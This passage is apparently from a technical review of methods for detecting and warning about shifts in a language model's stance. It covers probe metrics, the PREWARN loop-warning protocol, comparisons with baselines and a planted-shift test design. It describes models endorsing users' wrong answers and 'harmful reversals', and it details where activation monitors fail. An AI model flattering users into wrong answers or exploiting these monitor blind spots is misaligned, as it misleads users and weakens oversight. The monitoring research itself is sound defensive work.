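| 5 | no shift | 11 | 11 |
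| 6, 7 and 8 | no shift | no alarm | no alarm |

Both detectors raise an alarm in every response with a shift and in one of the four without. Suppose they also give each response the same highest score. Their AUC for whole responses is then identical, because it depends only on those scores. With a margin of two sentences, their other results are very different:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
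| Precision | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Median distance from the onset | 0.5 sentences before | 5 sentences after |

Detector B would be good enough to pick out responses for a person to read, but it wouldn't tell the reader where to look.

De Negri and colleagues showed the same problem with real probes' scores. They made one version of each probe by shuffling its scores within each response, and another by erasing every score except the highest. Neither change affects the highest score, so the AUC stays the same. Among failing responses with an alarm, the first alarm came before the failure in 95–96% with the shuffled scores and in 1–2% with only the highest score.

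### PREWARN

De Negri and colleagues published their protocol, PREWARN (pre-onset warning evaluation), in November 2026. Their case study covers responses that start repeating themselves and continue until they reach a 4,096-token limit. Apertus 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B each gave ten answers to each of 3,630 prompts on subjects such as mathematics, code and medicine.

A model judge, Claude Sonnet 5, checked the responses that reached the limit for loops and quoted the text where each loop began. Four reviewers then checked the test responses, one reviewer per response. They confirmed 97% to 99% of the judge's looping verdicts, depending on the model that wrote the response. In the confirmed cases, they left the judge's starting point unchanged 74% of the time for Apertus, 87% for Mistral and 92% for Llama.

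On Llama and Mistral, 97% of the judge's onsets were within 64 tokens of the reviewers'. Ten of the 139 Apertus onsets were 380 to 1,250 tokens late. A late onset makes a detector look better, because an alarm raised after the loop has begun can still count as a warning. The main results avoid this by using the reviewers' onsets. But the reviewers saw the judge's verdict and explanation, so they may have agreed with it more often than they would have on their own.

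PREWARN sets each threshold on validation data, here so that at most 5% of normal responses raise an alarm, and then keeps it fixed for the test. The main measures are:

- *Detection rate*: the share of failing responses with an alarm anywhere.
- *Early-warning rate*: among the failing responses with an alarm, the share whose first alarm comes before the onset.
- *Lead*: the median distance from the onset to the first alarm.
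- *Warning coverage*: the share of the 256 tokens before the onset that the detector flags.

The early-warning rate needs a baseline, because even a random alarm will often come before a loop that starts late. De Negri and colleagues therefore calculated the rate for alarms at random positions. They also tested six simple rules based on response length, repeated words or the model's confidence.

The probes were linear, and in training the positive label began 256 tokens before the onset so that the probes would respond before the repetition was visible. The table gives results for probes that read the model's own activations, each at the layer that worked best in validation.

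| | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looping responses in the test | 116 | 284 | 315 |
| AUC for whole responses | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Detection rate | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Early-warning rate, probe | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| Early-warning rate, best simple rule | 30% | 36% | 20% |
| Early-warning rate, random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Median first alarm of the probe | 172 tokens before | 137 tokens before | 108 tokens after |

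The probes raised alarms before most loops on two of the three models, and no simple rule did much better than random alarms. On Mistral, the probe helps detect a loop, but usually too late to prevent it.

The AUC would not have shown this. For Apertus, it was above 0.96 at every layer, while warning coverage was seven times as high at the best layer as at the worst. A rule that only checks whether a response reached the token limit had an AUC of at least 0.998 on all three models, although it can never warn. De Negri and colleagues also ranked 27 ways of training a probe. Their ranking by AUC in validation only weakly predicted the ranking by warning coverage in the test (a rank correlation of 0.33), but warning coverage in validation predicted it well (0.94). Warning coverage in validation is therefore a better basis than AUC for choosing a probe to give early warnings.

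Some of the warnings may reflect response length. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually began after the point where a normal response would have ended, and the probes flagged more tokens late in long normal responses. The early-warning rate was also lower on unfamiliar prompts, falling to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral on programming and medical questions from sources left out of the training.

A second kind of probe added small trainable adapters to the layers it read. It more than doubled warning coverage, but much of the increase came with extra flags far from the onset, and the early-warning rate hardly rose. It also needs a second pass through those layers.

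### What repetition can't show about stance

The argument about AUC also applies to stance, because the highest score doesn't show when something happened, whatever the detector is looking for. The lead times don't carry over, because an activation pattern that precedes a repetition loop is not evidence that one precedes a change of stance.

Loops are also easier to detect because they continue until the token limit, often for hundreds or thousands of tokens, whereas a phase of hedging may last two sentences. A response that changes its stance needn't be unusually long, so whole-response scores may be less uniformly high than they are for loops, and more useful for comparing detectors. Each looping response has one onset, which a reviewer can check by looking for repeated text, but a response can change its stance several times, and two careful readers may disagree about where.

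Randomness in sampling also limits how accurate early warnings can be. If 60% of the continuations from a certain sentence reverse the answer, even a perfect monitor that warns at that sentence will be wrong 40% of the time. After a false alarm, resampling from the point of the warning can show whether the detector made a mistake or the model could easily have reversed its answer.

### Probes against simple baselines

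Reading activations is only worthwhile if it improves on signals that are easier to obtain. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested this on wrong answers to 500 trivia questions from seven models. They compared a linear probe with the model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities of the tokens in its answer. The probe had the higher AUC only in the two smallest models, with 117 and 160 million parameters. In the other five, which had 410 million to 7 billion parameters, confidence was ahead by 0.023 to 0.101. (The abstract gives the largest gap as 0.157, which doesn't match the paper's own table.)

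The comparison favours confidence in one respect, because confidence used the whole answer while the probe used a single position among the first five. The probe can also run before the model generates the first token of the answer. But its AUC at that point was only 0.63 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, so an early flag would often be wrong.

Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, found a small difference in the other direction. They had a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation solve 200 competition problems, and tried to predict from the first 50 to 300 tokens whether its reasoning would end within 10,000 tokens. The probe did better than a classifier using token entropy, repeated phrases and length at eight of nine positions, with a mean gain of 0.035 in AUC. The gain was not statistically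 significant (p = 0.063). All nine positions come from the same 200 traces, so the eight wins are not independent evidence.

The probe's AUC was also only 0.56 to 0.62. Oladri and colleagues replaced any AUC below 0.5 with 1 minus its value, which makes even random predictions score slightly above 0.5 on average. A probe that ranks new cases the wrong way round has failed, so its score should stay below 0.5.

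Duszenko provides the closest comparison to stance, using "anchors", sentences that greatly change the chance that a model endorses a user's wrong answer. Duszenko tested whether a probe and a word-frequency classifier could distinguish anchors towards the wrong answer from anchors towards the right one. This test used anchors that changed the share of correct answers by at least 20 points. The table gives accuracy with both classes weighted equally.

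| Model | Probe | Word frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, Llama 8B | 91.9% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, Qwen 7B | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, Qwen 1.5B | 75.2% | 72.3% |
| Falcon-H1R 7B | 67.2% | 75.9% |

Duszenko suggests that Falcon keeps the relevant information in a part of its architecture that the probe didn't read. Another possibility is that the word classifier had more information, since it read every word of the sentence and the probe read only the last token's activation. Either way, activations helped a great deal in one model and not clearly in the rest, so a result from one model is a poor guide to results in another.

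### Comparing sequence methods with probes

No published study appears to have tested lag-sequential analysis, hidden Markov models or change-point detection alongside activation probes on the same responses with labelled stance onsets, so it is unclear which approach locates shifts best.

Itkin's study comes closest, because it ran CUSUM and ordinary classifiers on the same labelled hallucinations. But its features came from the text and token probabilities, not activations. Adding CUSUM to a classifier cut the detection delay by about 4.5 tokens, whether the classifier was linear or nonlinear. This suggests using the two together, with a probe to score each token and a sequence method to detect when the scores change.

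A few systems already combine them for other purposes. *NEX* (2026) fits a two-state hidden Markov model to a measure of how quickly new neurons become active during a reasoning trace, after removing the downward trend caused by unused neurons running out. *External Observers May See More Clearly* adds a layer that penalizes impossible label sequences, such as a hallucination that continues without having started. This makes the classifier mark an onset before it labels the rest of the span. De Negri and colleagues describe an earlier loop detector that accumulates probe scores with a cumulative-sum rule. It warned before 64% to 76% of loops, but with false-positive rates of 24% to 34%.

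### A test with planted shifts

Natural shifts can be rare, and people may disagree about where they start. An experimenter can create many more by inserting a reversal at a known sentence, but a detector may then pick up signs of the insertion instead of the change in stance. *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, for example, planted wrong numbers in calculations. A probe on activations averaged over the whole trace separated altered from unaltered traces with an AUC of about 0.91 at layer 0, where the model has done very little processing. Such a probe may be detecting unusual input instead of the model's response to an error.

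The averaging also made the timing less precise. Once the wrong number entered the average, the score stayed above the threshold for the rest of the trace. Scoring each token or a short window would locate a shift better.

The following design includes matched responses to control for the insertion:

1. Sample responses to at least 250 prompts, and keep one per prompt that holds the same answer throughout.
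2. Cut each response at a random sentence and make three copies. Add a reversal to the first ("No, the capital is Canberra"), a confirmation to the second ("Yes, the capital is Sydney") and a quotation to the third ("Some people say the capital is Canberra").
3. Let the model continue each copy. Keep the set if the first copy builds on the new answer and the other two keep the old one, and report how many sets this removes.
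4. Divide the remaining sets by prompt into training, threshold and test groups. Put at least 59 in the threshold group for a 5% false-alarm limit, and about 100 in the test group. With 100 onsets, the 95% margin of error for recall is at most about 10 percentage points.
5. Fix the threshold using the copies without a reversal, then measure recall and delay on the reversals and false alarms on the other copies.
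6. Run the same detector, with the same threshold, on natural shifts that two annotators have labelled independently.

The second copy shows whether the detector reacts to any inserted sentence, and the third shows whether it reacts to the mention of another answer. The baselines to run alongside the detector are a search for cue words, a word-frequency classifier, a classifier given only the position, and the model's token probabilities.

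Planted shifts can't measure early warning, because the experimenter chose their positions at random, so nothing in the earlier text could predict them. But they can reveal a faulty test. If a detector gives early warnings on planted shifts clearly more often than random alarms do, either it is biased towards early positions or it has access to later text. Testing whether early warning is possible requires natural shifts, which is why the sixth step is necessary.

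### Choosing a method

The best method depends mainly on whether the analyst wants to study a habit across many responses, divide a response into phases, locate one shift, or predict a shift.

| Question | Method | Access | Responses needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit: does one move tend to follow another? | Lag-sequential analysis | Text | Dozens to hundreds, more for rare codes | Labelling |
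| Phase: which sentences belong to the same stretch? | Hidden Markov model | Text, probabilities or activations | Many to fit the model, then one at a time | Labelling or collecting the signal |
| Location: where did the stated answer change? | Position codes from people or a judge | Text | One, plus a labelled sample to check the judge | Labelling |
| Location: where did the model's disposition change? | Offline change-point detection on forced answers, resampled outcomes or a probe | Ability to continue the response, or activations | One, plus some without a shift to set the penalty; many more to train a probe | Resampling, up to tens of millions of tokens for a long trace |
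| Alarm soon after a shift | CUSUM on token probabilities or a probe | Probabilities or activations | At least 59 without a shift, plus labelled shifts for training and testing | Labelling and training, then little per token |
| Early warning | Probe trained on the tokens before the onset | Activations | Probably hundreds of labelled shifts | Labelling and training, then little per token |

The figure for early warning is a guess based on PREWARN, whose training data contained 567 to 1,668 looping responses per model.

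A practical way to choose is to go through these steps in order:

1. Write down the question and how precise the answer has to be. A reviewer may need only the right paragraph, while a monitor that stops a response may need to act within a few tokens.
2. Check what access is available. With text alone, use labels. If the service can continue a partial response, add forced answers or resampling. With token probabilities, a running alarm is possible without activations, as in *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, which combines repetition with sudden rises in entropy. Probes require activations.
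3. Count the independent prompts. With only a few, study each response separately and don't try to estimate habits or train a probe.
4. Start with the cheapest signal that could answer the question, and keep a more expensive one only if it does better on held-out responses at the same false-alarm rate. Save full resampling for responses where the cheaper signals disagree.
5. Test the whole detector, including its threshold and any smoothing, on responses like those it will be used on.

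For example, an auditor with 2,000 finished transcripts and no access to the model could have a judge record the position in every sentence, then check a sample by hand. The first sentence with a new position is the onset, so the auditor doesn't need a change-point method. A developer who wants to stop harmful reversals in a model with public weights could begin with CUSUM on token probabilities, then train a probe and see whether it raises alarms earlier without interrupting more of the responses that never change stance.
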